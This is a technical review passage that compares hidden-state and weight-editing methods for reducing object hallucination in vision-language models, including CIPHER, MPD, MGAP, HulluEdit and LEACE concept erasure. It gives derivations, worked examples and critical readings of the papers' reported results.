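Nullu's pairs share an image and differ in their words. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIPHER, which keeps the words the same and varies the image. The method starts with 5,000 COCO images and their true captions, and uses GPT-3.5 to add plausible but absent objects to each caption. It then adds noise to each image up to the halfway point of a diffusion process, and the image generator Stable Diffusion removes the noise, guided by the false caption. The resulting image keeps the original layout but may contain an object that was not there, such as a bunch of grapes. CIPHER makes five versions of each image, for a total of 25,000.

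Dastmalchi and colleagues then give the vision-language model the *true* caption with the original image and with each altered one. They average the hidden states over the caption's tokens and over the five versions, subtract the average for the original, and apply an SVD to the differences. During generation, they project the leading directions out of the model's hidden states in layers 16 to 32.

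CIPHER isolates a different cause from Nullu because it changes the image and keeps the text fixed. A model that ignored the image would have identical states in both conditions, so every difference would be zero. Nothing in CIPHER's subspace can therefore come from the text alone, and Dastmalchi and colleagues describe their target as vision-induced hallucination. With Nullu's pairs, the same model would still produce differences because their text differs. CIPHER's contrast can still capture habits that an object in the image triggers, such as giving the usual number of legs for a parrot.

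CIPHER's CHAIR_S was 13.05 on LLaVA-1.5, 18.48 on MiniGPT-4 and 13.60 on mPLUG-Owl2, in each case two to three points below Nullu's published score, with slightly higher BLEU. When Dastmalchi and colleagues altered both the image and the caption, CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 was 15.71. They conclude that visual contrasts give cleaner directions. However, their figures for the text-only condition exactly match Nullu's published ones, so they probably did not rerun that condition with CIPHER's projection. If so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the directions' source, because the two methods also differ in how many directions they use and how they apply them.

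The second argument is that linear classifiers separate original from altered images with 86 to 89% accuracy, but true from false captions with only 73 to 80%. The higher accuracy on images may be due to traces left by Stable Diffusion. Noising and regenerating a picture changes its textures even if no object appears or disappears, and averaging five versions does not remove a change that all five share. A control would be to regenerate each image under its true caption and subtract the result from the altered version.

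Two other results fit poorly with the idea that the error is specifically visual. As Dastmalchi and colleagues added noise to the test images, the unedited model hallucinated more, and CIPHER's advantage grew when the noise was severe. But a model that gets little information from the image relies mostly on its prior. Projection also worked almost equally well in layers 8–16 (13.52) and 16–32 (13.05), but much less well in layers 16–24 (18.10), which is hard to explain by any account of where hallucination arises. Perhaps the subspace represents the sort of object that GPT-3.5 tends to add, and removing it makes the model less likely to mention such objects, regardless of why it would have mentioned them.

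### Editing weights or editing hidden states

CIPHER's projection of the hidden state is a stronger intervention than Nullu's projection of the weights, even with the same $V$. Each layer adds to a running total, and Nullu cleans only what the MLP adds. Take $V = (1, 1)^{\top}/\sqrt{2}$, a state of $(5, 1)$ before the MLP, and an MLP that adds $(3, 1)$:

| | MLP adds | State after the layer | Part of the state along $V$ |
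|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (3, 1) | (8, 2) | (5, 5) |
| Weight edit | (1, −1) | (6, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Hidden-state projection | (3, 1) | (3, −3) | (0, 0) |

After the weight edit, the state still contains whatever earlier layers and attention added along $V$. If the language prior enters mostly through attention to the question, Nullu does not remove that part. This may make Nullu safer, since the model keeps some of any useful content in those directions, but it also makes a null result harder to interpret.

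In practice, a hidden-state edit is more flexible than a weight edit. A weight edit changes the processing of every token, including those of the image and the question, and a developer has to reload the old weights to switch it off. A hidden-state edit can apply only to the words being generated, or only to some inputs, and its strength is adjustable. It needs access to the model's internals during use but adds very little computation. Dastmalchi and colleagues measured the same throughput for CIPHER as for greedy decoding.

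### MPD: an attempt to edit fewer weights

*HIME* (2026) objects that some of the directions that separate false captions from true ones may also carry ordinary meaning, and it weights the hidden states by attention before the SVD. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing edits make captions more repetitive and less coherent, and proposes a method called MPD.

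MPD first runs an SVD on the states for true captions only and keeps up to 2,500 directions as the faithful subspace. It treats the part of the false captions' states outside that subspace as hallucination. (The printed formula uses the singular vectors that combine examples, but this description requires those that combine hidden dimensions.) MPD then compares this part with the weight vectors of individual neurons and projects only the 6,000 most similar vectors in each layer.

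MPD edits fewer weights, but still more than half of the 11,008 such vectors in each MLP layer of LLaVA-1.5. It also removes every direction in the remainder, which could be as many as 1,596 in a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions, compared with Nullu's four. The stronger evidence for selective editing comes from a test in which Zhu and colleagues varied the number of vectors edited. Editing 1,000 per layer, about 9% of the total, lowered CHAIR_S to 14.5. Editing 5,000 lowered it to 13.1, and editing more brought no further gain.

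In the main comparison, MPD scored 12.8 on LLaVA-1.5, 19.4 on MiniGPT-4 and 14.0 on mPLUG-Owl2, within a point of CIPHER on each. MPD is more sensitive than Nullu to the depth of the edited layers. When Zhu and colleagues edited only layers 30–32, CHAIR_S was 20.1, about the same as with no edit.

The results in Zhu and colleagues' appendix contradict their claim of no loss in performance. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, LLaVA-1.5's average score fell from 2.26 to 1.57, while the share of answers with hallucinations barely changed (0.60 to 0.58). For MiniGPT-4, that share rose from 0.71 to 0.79. They nevertheless write that MPD has the best scores and the lowest hallucination rates on all three models. The results on AMBER are better. MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate fell from 69.2% to 45.7%, while its coverage fell by two points. The other two models improved a little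 with almost no change in coverage.

MPD narrows down which weights to edit, but like Nullu and CIPHER, it removes the same directions for every image. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) instead clusters the caption differences, computes a subspace for each cluster, and combines these subspaces differently for each input.

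## The view that priors are partly useful and should be weakened selectively

An edit that removes the same directions from every hidden state removes them even where they help. In a badly lit photograph of a kitchen, a model that expects a tap above the sink will probably identify the dark shape there correctly. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, ICML, 2026) argues that language priors can both help and mislead. The expectation that bananas are yellow misleads a model when the banana is blue, but makes its answer more stable when the banana is yellow. The paper therefore proposes weakening the prior only where it conflicts with the image.

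### When a prior helps

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a prior should have. Let $L(y) = \log \frac{P(v \mid x, y)}{P(v \mid x)}$ be the support that the image $v$ lends to the answer $y$. Then

$$\log P(y \mid x, v) = \log P(y \mid x) + L(y)$$

The prior always counts fully, and a clear picture outweighs it because $L$ is large. Putting these exact probabilities into the formula for VCD in place of the model's scores gives

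$$(1+\alpha)\log P(y \mid x, v) - \alpha \log P(y \mid x) = \log P(y \mid x) + (1+\alpha)\,L(y)$$

So VCD would leave the prior in place and multiply the visual evidence by $1+\alpha$. This is correct if the model underweights the image by exactly that factor, but it overcorrects a model that already weighs the image properly. Suppose that in a dim photograph of a ripe banana, the prior favours "yellow" over "green" by 2 units of log-odds, while the murky colours favour "green" by 1.5. The best answer is "yellow", by 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the visual evidence for "green" doubles to 3, and the answer becomes "green".

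Models rely more on the prior as the image gets worse, as they should. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, removed the colour in steps, and asked six models for the colour of either "the banana" or, neutrally, "the object". Naming the object made the models less likely to report the colour shown. In five of the six, this effect grew from 6–12% of the neutral answer on clean images to 10–36% at the fourth step. Xie and Alanwar could not tell whether it grew by the right amount, because the Bayesian prediction they wanted to compare it with failed a calibration check.

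The evidence that uniform correction does harm is less clear. Zhuang and colleagues found that VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on all three kinds of POPE question, including the random ones (from 88.9% to 87.6%), where the prior seldom misleads. Three other papers give results for VCD with the same model on random questions. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) also reports a loss, of 0.8 points, but *HulluEdit* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.6 points, and *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) a gain of 1.5.

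VCD may also be a poor test of what removing a prior does. Yin and colleagues attribute its effect on POPE to a general push towards "yes", which helps on questions where the model says "yes" too rarely and hurts where it says "yes" too often. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, checked whether, on questions that LLaVA-1.5 answers with "yes", VCD pushes harder against hallucinated answers than against correct ones. It did so 52.3% of the time, and the confidence interval included 50%, or chance.

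### Manifold departure

Zhuang and colleagues explain the harm geometrically. They assume that a model's hidden states normally lie close to a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. An edit can push a state off this manifold into regions where states rarely occur, making the model's next-word probabilities unreliable. They call this manifold departure.

To approximate the distance to the surface, they collect a bank $S$ of last-layer states from normal decoding and average the distances from a state $h$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the bank:

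$$d_k(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s \in \mathrm{NN}_k(h)} \lVert h - s \rVert$$

A state counts as abnormal if this distance exceeds a threshold that only a small fraction of the normal states exceed. In LLaVA-1.5, 150 of 3,000 states were abnormal without any edit. This is exactly 5%, so it probably just reflects the choice of threshold. With VCD, the count rose to 515 at $\alpha = 0.25$, 2,589 at 0.5 and 3,000 at 1, which is full strength. With the paper's own method, manifold-guided adaptive projection (MGAP), it was 402 at full strength.

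The same paper's figures for LLaVA-1.5 show that the count is a poor guide to how well a method works. In the table, ICD contrasts the normal run with one given a misleading instruction, and HalTrapper limits the influence of earlier text in long answers.

| Method | Abnormal states at full strength (of 3,000) | POPE accuracy, adversarial | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
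| Unedited | 150 | 80.2% | 47.9% |
| VCD | 3,000 | 78.6% | 38.1% |
| ICD | 1,887 | 82.7% | 37.3% |
| HalTrapper | 2,989 | 80.3% | 36.3% |
| MGAP | 402 | 84.6% | 35.1% |

HalTrapper made nearly every state abnormal, yet it matched the unedited model on POPE and came within about a point of MGAP on AMBER. One reason may be that the measure uses states from the last layer, which are converted directly into word scores, so an unusual state has no later layers to disrupt. Doubling a state's length, for example, would move it far from its neighbours but leave the ranking of the words unchanged. The comparison also favours methods that move the state less, because the same $\alpha$ produces steps of different lengths in different methods.

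### How MGAP works

MGAP estimates a prior subspace once and then weakens each state's component in it by a varying amount:

1. Run the model on 50 text prompts with an empty image and record a last-layer state for each.
2. Centre these states, compute their SVD and keep the top five directions as the columns of $V$.
3. For each new token, subtract a fraction of the state's projection onto the subspace:

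$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - \alpha\,\gamma\,\delta\,VV^{\top}h, \qquad \gamma = \tanh(\lambda H), \qquad \delta = 1 - \cos(h, VV^{\top}h)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain and grows with its uncertainty. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $\lambda$ sets the sensitivity to entropy.

MGAP estimates its subspace from blind states without comparing them with sighted ones. After centring, $V$ describes only how the prompts differ from one another. *Training-Free Interventions* notes that high-variance directions generally depend on the make-up of the examples, and MGAP uses just 50 prompts. MGAP also centres the states to estimate $V$ but projects the uncentred state. If the blind states lie between 9 and 11 along some direction, $V$ is estimated from the variation around 10, but the edit shrinks the entire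 value.

### What δ measures

Zhuang and colleagues introduce $\delta$ as a measure of conflict between the prior and the image, but it depends only on how much of the state lies in the subspace. For an orthogonal projection $P = VV^{\top}$, the dot product $h^{\top}Ph$ equals $\lVert Ph \rVert^2$, so

$$\cos(h, Ph) = \frac{\lVert Ph \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert Ph \rVert} = \frac{\lVert Ph \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = r$$

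where $r$ is the length of the prior component relative to the length of the whole state. Hence $\delta = 1 - r$. The table gives the effect of this factor when $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1.

| Prior component before the edit, $r$ | Fraction of it removed, $\delta$ | Length removed, relative to the state | Length of prior component left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
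| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

MGAP removes the largest fraction of the prior component when that component is smallest, and it does not change a state that lies entirely within the subspace. It removes $r(1-r)$ of the state's length, which is never more than a quarter. Zhuang and colleagues prove a looser bound of $\alpha$ times the full length. The small size of these changes could by itself explain much of the low count of abnormal states.

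The MGAP paper interprets a small $\delta$ as agreement between the image and the prior, but conflict can produce the same value. Suppose the first axis is the prior subspace and the second represents the banana's colour in the picture, positive for yellow and negative for blue. The states $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ both have $r = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.4$, so MGAP treats the yellow and the blue banana alike. If the model ignores the picture and its state lies almost entirely in the prior subspace, $\delta$ is close to zero and MGAP does almost nothing, although this is where a correction would matter most.

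The entropy factor is better supported. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports higher entropy for hallucinated nouns than for correct ones. But a strong prior can also make a model confident in a wrong answer. If the model gives "yellow" 99% probability and "blue" 1%, the entropy is 0.056, so with $\lambda = 1$ the edit removes less than 6% of the prior component. Even if the two words were equally likely, $\gamma$ would be only 0.6. In long captions, the factor may be close to its maximum most of the time. *First Logit Boosting* measured an average entropy of 1.8 over all tokens and 2.3 over nouns, which would give $\gamma$ values of 0.95 and 0.98.

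### What MGAP achieves

The main results are as follows, with POPE figures given as accuracies.

| Model | Method | POPE, random | POPE, popular | POPE, adversarial | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | unedited | 88.9 | 86.2 | 80.2 | 47.4 | 23.5 |
| | MGAP | 90.6 | 88.1 | 84.6 | 26.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | unedited | 91.5 | 84.2 | 80.0 | 33.6 | 8.7 |
| | MGAP | 91.8 | 86.4 | 83.1 | 26.8 | 8.1 |

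The main POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5 mix different settings. In the paper's tuning tables, the score for random questions matches the run with $\alpha = 0.75$, while the other two match the run with $\lambda = 0.5$, which scored only 89.8 on random questions. This explains why the full method scores slightly less in the ablation study (90.1, 87.9 and 83.9) than in the main results. Choosing the best setting for each kind of question on the test itself inflates the results, though by less than a point here, and the gains remain with a single setting.

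On LLaVA-1.5, MGAP seems to make the model both more discerning and more cautious. The adversarial scores imply that its rate of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 15% for absent objects and from 91% to 84% for present ones. Its $d'$, which measures how well it distinguishes present objects from absent ones, rose from 1.84 to 2.04. On Qwen3-VL, $d'$ barely changed, going from 2.01 to 1.99, so the three-point gain in accuracy came entirely from saying "yes" less often.

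The captions show a similar contrast between the models. Judging from precision and F1, LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned about 70% of the objects present, up from 60%, and far fewer of the objects they mentioned were not in the image. However, the baseline CHAIR_I of 23.5 is unusually high, since other teams report about 15 for this model. For Qwen3-VL, CHAIR_S fell by a fifth but CHAIR_I barely changed, and the estimated share of real objects mentioned fell from 58% to 55%. Its captions probably contain fewer errors mainly because they name fewer objects.

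The ablations support both factors only weakly. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S rose from 26.2 with the full method to 31.6 without $\delta$ and 35.4 without the entropy factor. On POPE, removing either factor made the model less likely to answer "yes". But both factors are at most 1, so removing one also makes the edit stronger. A weaker edit that treats every token alike might bring the same benefit. To rule this out, Zhuang and colleagues would have needed to test a constant factor that removes as much on average as the full method.

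MGAP took 1.05 seconds per sample, compared with 0.48 for the unedited model and 2.14 for VCD. In a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions, the projection needs only about 41,000 multiplications per token, which is negligible next to the billions in a normal run. The extra time therefore probably comes from the implementation.

### Other signals for when to intervene

Alvi and colleagues ran the kind of control that MGAP lacks. Their method adds a visual vector when risk exceeds a threshold, much as REVIS does, but lowers the threshold when the model was uncertain about the preceding word. To separate the effect of better timing from that of more frequent editing, they also tested a lower fixed threshold that triggers equally often. The scores are for LLaVA-1.5, averaged over ten samples of 500 images.

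| Rule for adding the vector | Steps edited | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 53.0 | 15.3 |
| Fixed threshold | 21.0% | 32.0 | 14.3 |
| Lower fixed threshold | 58.2% | 30.5 | 14.0 |
| Threshold that depends on entropy | 58.0% | 29.0 | 13.6 |

Of the 24-point reduction in CHAIR_S, only 1.5 points come from timing the edits by uncertainty. Alvi and colleagues call this margin modest and give no confidence intervals. The captions also became 9% shorter. The advantage over a fixed threshold grew with length, from 0.5 points at 64 tokens to 3.0 at 512. Timing the edits this way doesn't improve one-word answers, because there is no preceding word whose entropy can be measured. The whole method added only about 2% to the running time.

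A more direct way to detect conflict is to compare the model's predictions with and without the image, but researchers disagree about how to use the result. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) derives a prior prediction from the model's early layers and subtracts it when it diverges from the image-based one. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the text-only scores more strongly when the two predictions *agree*. They found that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between LLaVA-1.5's predictions with and without the image was lower when it hallucinated on POPE (0.46) than when it did not (1.20). Agreement can be a sign of hallucination because a model that doesn't use the image gives the same answer without it.

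Neither rule can be right in all cases, because agreement has two possible causes. The model may have ignored a blue banana, or it may have seen a yellow one. In practice NoLan's rule makes little difference. Its strength is

$$\alpha = 0.8\,\big(\tanh(1/D) + 1\big)$$

where $D$ is the average of the divergence in both directions. Inserting the averages that Ren and colleagues report gives about 1.59 for hallucinated answers and 1.45 for the others. The subtraction also limits itself, because the correction is zero whenever the two sets of scores are identical, whatever $\alpha$ is. VCD has the same property, so it is already more selective than the description "uniform suppression" suggests.

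*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to decide when to apply contrastive decoding, arguing that using it at every step can spoil correct captions. The classifier uses attention patterns over the words leading up to a noun, because the paper found that signs of hallucination build up before the hallucinated noun appears. Before these nouns, the multimodal model paid less attention per token to the prompt and to its own earlier text, whereas a simple language-prior account would predict more.

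This could be partly because the classifier uses the length of the caption so far. Hu and colleagues divide the attention to earlier text by the number of words already written, which lowers the value late in a caption, where hallucinations are most common. They also discard every correct noun after the first hallucinated one, so their correct examples tend to come from earlier in the caption.

### HulluEdit: protecting the visual evidence

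Instead of trying to detect conflict, one can protect what comes from the image and weaken the rest. HulluEdit builds new subspaces for each input as the model writes:

1. Store the hidden states of the image tokens at an intermediate layer, which is layer 26 in LLaVA-1.5.
2. Give more weight to image tokens that resemble the current last-layer state $h$, and take the top eight directions of a weighted SVD. They form the visual subspace $U$.
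3. Take the stored states of recent text, subtract from each its component in $U$, and keep the top five directions of what remains. They form the prior subspace $P$.
4. Split $h$ into its visual part $h_U$, its prior part $h_P$ and a remainder $h_R$, and shrink the prior part and the remainder.

(From here on $P$ is a matrix with five columns, and the projection onto them is $PP^{\top}$.)

Suppressing the prior part cannot change the visual part. Each text state $t$ becomes $\tilde t = t - UU^{\top}t$ in the third step. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular and have length one, so $U^{\top}U = I$ and

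$$U^{\top}\tilde t = U^{\top}t - U^{\top}UU^{\top}t = 0$$

The columns of $P$ are combinations of these vectors, which gives $U^{\top}P = 0$. If we now subtract any fraction $c$ of the prior part,

$$U^{\top}\big(h - c\,PP^{\top}h\big) = U^{\top}h - c\,(U^{\top}P)\,P^{\top}h = U^{\top}h$$

The remainder is perpendicular to $U$ as well, so shrinking it is equally safe for the visual part. The full edit is

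$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h_U + \frac{h_P}{1+\lambda_n+\lambda_p} + \frac{h_R}{1+\lambda_n}$$

where $\lambda_n$ grows as the visual share of the state's squared length falls, and $\lambda_p$ grows with the prior share.

With the published constants, HulluEdit shrinks the prior part of a state and the non-visual remainder by about the same factor. For example, if 20% of the state's squared length is visual and 10% lies in the prior subspace, then $\lambda_n = 2.4$ and $\lambda_p \approx 0.03$, so HulluEdit multiplies the prior part by 0.292 and the remainder by 0.294. The prior directions still seem to matter, because shrinking only the prior part lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 20.4 to 14.7, while shrinking only the remainder lowered it to 16.8. Shrinking both lowered it to 13.0.

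The subspace also adapts less to each word than one would expect from the procedure. The weights come from a softmax over cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so no image token can have more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another, and typical differences will be much smaller. Equal weights gave a CHAIR_S of 13.7, so nearly all of the benefit comes from fitting the subspace to the image.

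HulluEdit provides some of the best evidence for selective editing. It edits a state only when the visual share is low or the prior share is high. When Lin and colleagues removed this condition, CHAIR_S rose from 13.0 to 22.9, which is worse than the unedited model. Removing REVIS's threshold harmed the same model even more. In both cases, an edit that helps when applied to some tokens does harm when applied to all of them, although neither team compared its rule with one that picks the same number of tokens at random.

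### How well HulluEdit works

Lin and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens, so their CHAIR scores are not comparable with MGAP's.

| Model | CHAIR_S, unedited → HulluEdit | CHAIR_I, unedited → HulluEdit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.4 → 13.0 | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4 → 23.6 | 12.2 → 8.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9 → 13.6 | 8.6 → 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 15.6 → 13.2 | 6.2 → 6.0 |
| Intern2.5-VL | 15.4 → 12.8 | 5.4 → 5.1 |

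The method works well on the three older models, though Nullu's fixed subspace did better on MiniGPT-4 (21.4). Like REVIS and MGAP, it helps less on newer models, where the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated hardly changes. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 34.3% to 22.4%, while coverage fell by two points.

The POPE results are more convincing than MGAP's. On adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 82.5%. The scores imply that it said "yes" to about 23% of absent objects, down from 31%, and to slightly more present objects than before. Discernment improved from about 1.6 to 1.9, so the gain does not come from a greater tendency to say "no". However, the gain may owe little to the prior subspace, because Lin and colleagues describe the text store as holding states from earlier decoding steps. For a one-word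 answer, that store would be empty unless it also includes the question.

The prior subspace probably also contains information other than priors. The model generated the stored text with the image as input, so the states behind it also carry visual information, grammar and the topic of the caption. Suppressing that information could make the text less coherent. One caption that Lin and colleagues present as a success no longer mentions the invented backpack, but it contains the phrase "there is a signpost signifying National Forest sign" and mentions the sign twice more.

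### When prior and evidence share directions

The proof guarantees that the edit preserves everything in $U$, including any part of the prior that lies there. Alvi and colleagues measured such an overlap in LLaVA-1.5. The average difference between states with and without the image had a cosine of 0.40 with a prior direction computed from wrong and right answers given without the image. If a prior direction had the same overlap with HulluEdit's visual subspace, 40% of its length would remain even if $h_P$ were removed completely. The remaining part would also count as visual evidence and make the method less likely to intervene. This concern is realistic because *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* found that some image tokens decode to the usual answer instead of the correct one.

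Evidence can also lie outside $U$, because $U$'s eight directions cannot capture everything that 576 image tokens represent. HulluEdit shrinks what they miss. With HulluEdit, LLaVA-1.5's MME score for counting fell from 118 to 105 out of 200, while its scores for existence, position and colour rose. Lin and colleagues suggest that information about number may lie in the remainder.

A method has to treat the shared part as either evidence or prior. HulluEdit treats it as evidence and keeps it, whereas REVIS and Alvi and colleagues treat it as prior and remove it from the vector they add to the model's state. Alvi and colleagues scaled their vectors to the same length and found that removing the overlap lowered hallucination in captions. In their setting, including the shared part in the added vector therefore did more harm than good, but deleting it from the state itself could still remove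 information that the model needs to recognise what is in the picture.

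## LEACE: erasing everything a linear classifier can read

Methods such as Nullu, MGAP and HulluEdit remove or shrink part of a hidden state, but none guarantees that the unwanted information is gone. Fairness researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to remove gender from word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older language software used to represent words. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender subspace in these vectors and projected it out. A classifier can often still find gender in the remaining directions, so Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict a concept such as gender, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on what is left until a new classifier fails.

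Iterative projection can take dozens of rounds, and each one may delete something useful. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) replaces the loop with a single formula. The method, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest edit after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

### What linear guardedness means

Let $X$ be a hidden state and $Z$ its label, for example 1 if the model was reading a hallucinated caption and 0 if it was reading an accurate one. A linear predictor computes $b + w^{\top}X$. The states linearly guard the label if, for every convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the average state is the same in every class.

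One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss $\mathcal{L}$, replacing each state by the average of its class can only lower the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + w^{\top}X,\, Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + w^{\top}\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z],\, Z)\big]$$

If the class averages are equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so no linear predictor can beat one. For the other half, start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy and see whether a small nonzero $w$ would help. With $p$ for the share of examples labelled 1 and $\mu_1, \mu_0$ for the class means, the gradient at $w = 0$ is

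$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - Z)\,X\big] = -\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = -p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Unless the means are equal, this gradient is not zero, and a small step along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss.

The guarantee applies to convex losses, so it doesn't cover accuracy. For example, if the states of one class are −1, −1 and 2 and those of the other are 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but guessing the class from the sign is right two times out of three. A classifier trained with cross-entropy would not find that rule. The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the means, so an eraser fitted on one dataset may leave information that a linear classifier can read in another.

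### The smallest edit

An edit of the form $Ph + b$ makes the class means equal if and only if the matrix $P$ sends their difference to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE is the one that changes the states least on average. Write $d = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z)$, which for a binary label is a multiple of the mean difference, $\mu$ for the overall mean, and $S$ for the covariance of all the states together, which we take to be invertible. The edit is

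$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - \frac{d^{\top}S^{-1}(h - \mu)}{d^{\top}S^{-1}d}\,d$$

and its linear part is

$$P = I - \frac{d\,d^{\top}S^{-1}}{d^{\top}S^{-1}d}$$

To see why, let $Q = I - P$ be the matrix that produces the subtracted part. The constraint $Pd = 0$ becomes $Qd = d$, and the mean squared change is the trace of $QSQ^{\top}$. We can therefore solve for each row $q_i$ of $Q$ separately, minimising $q_i^{\top}Sq_i$ subject to $q_i^{\top}d = d_i$. The solution is $q_i = d_i\,S^{-1}d \,/\, (d^{\top}S^{-1}d)$, and stacking the rows gives the formula. Since each row is optimal on its own, LEACE remains optimal if changes in some dimensions matter more than changes in others.

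The vector $S^{-1}d$ is the direction least-squares regression would use to predict the label. LEACE measures the state along that direction and subtracts a multiple of $d$. An orthogonal projection uses $d$ for both steps.

Take two equally common classes with means $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and a total covariance of

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

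LEACE sends the state $(2, 2)$ to $(1, 2)$, while orthogonal projection sends it to $(0, 2)$. Both edits move both class means to $(0, 0)$. The mean squared change is 1.5 for LEACE and 2 for orthogonal projection.

LEACE can keep more than orthogonal projection because the two coordinates are correlated. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it carries no linear information about the label, but it helps predict the first. Orthogonal projection replaces the first coordinate with zero, while LEACE replaces it with the value predicted from the second, which here is half the second coordinate.

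LEACE makes the smallest change on average, but not for every state. Orthogonal projection would leave $(0, 2)$ unchanged, whereas LEACE moves it to $(1, 2)$, which is longer. In a deep network, this lengthening can become extreme. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer, the states of some models grew without limit at particular layers. They solved this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. The guarantee still holds because both matrices send $d$ to zero, so any weighted average of them does too.

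For more than two classes, LEACE rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions that covary with the labels, and undoes the rescaling. With k classes, this removes at most k − 1 dimensions. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech labels from the text model BERT. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label.

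### Projection and steering by the same standard

Projecting out the mean difference also sends $d$ to zero, so it hides the label from linear classifiers as fully as LEACE does, but with a larger edit. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two edits coincide if the states have mean zero and identity covariance. Any multiple of the identity also works, as does any covariance $S$ that has $d$ as an eigenvector, because $S^{-1}d$ then points along $d$. The mean-zero condition matters in practice because plain projection also deletes the overall mean's component along $d$, which LEACE leaves in place.

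Removing the top $k$ SVD directions guards the label only if their span contains the mean difference between classes, which SVD does not ensure. The span from Nullu's uncentred SVD will nearly contain it if the mean is large relative to the spread, but MGAP's centred directions are not chosen to capture any difference between classes.

Removing most of the gap between the class means may not be enough either. Suppose the means differ by $(10, 1)$ and an edit deletes the first axis, leaving about a tenth of the gap. If the states within each class have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the second axis, the means are still ten standard deviations apart, and a new classifier will separate the classes almost perfectly.

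INLP can fail in its first round for a different reason. It deletes the classifier's weight direction, $S^{-1}d$, instead of $d$. In the worked example, the weights of a least-squares classifier point along $(2, -1)$. Projecting that direction out moves the class means to $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(-0.2, -0.4)$, which still differ. The second round must then delete the only remaining direction, so INLP erases the entire state, while LEACE removes only one dimension.

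Adding a vector can also achieve guardedness, provided that it is added to one class only. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, asked for the smallest affine edit that changes only the states of a source class and brings their mean to that of a target class. The answer is to add the mean difference. The proof needs one line, with expectations over the source class and $s$ for the edit:

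$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(H) - H\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert \mathbb{E}[s(H) - H]\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_{\mathrm{target}} - \mu_{\mathrm{source}}\rVert^2$$

A constant shift reaches this bound, so no edit can do better. Singh and colleagues also derive a version that matches the covariances of the two classes, for cases where the classes differ in spread as well as mean.

Applying the theorem requires knowing which states belong to the source class. Adding the same vector to every state, as VTI does, shifts both class means equally and leaves the label exactly as readable as before, so the theorem does not justify VTI. REVIS steers only when its risk score passes a threshold. This amounts to guessing the label, so the theorem applies to REVIS only to the extent that the guess is right.

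Here are these edits on the example with class means $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$:

| Edit | New class means | Mean squared change | Guards the label | Needs each state's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 1.5 | yes | no |
| Project out the mean difference | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 2 | yes | no |
| One round of INLP | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) | 1.2 | no | no |
| Add (2, 0) to every state | (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 4 | no | no |
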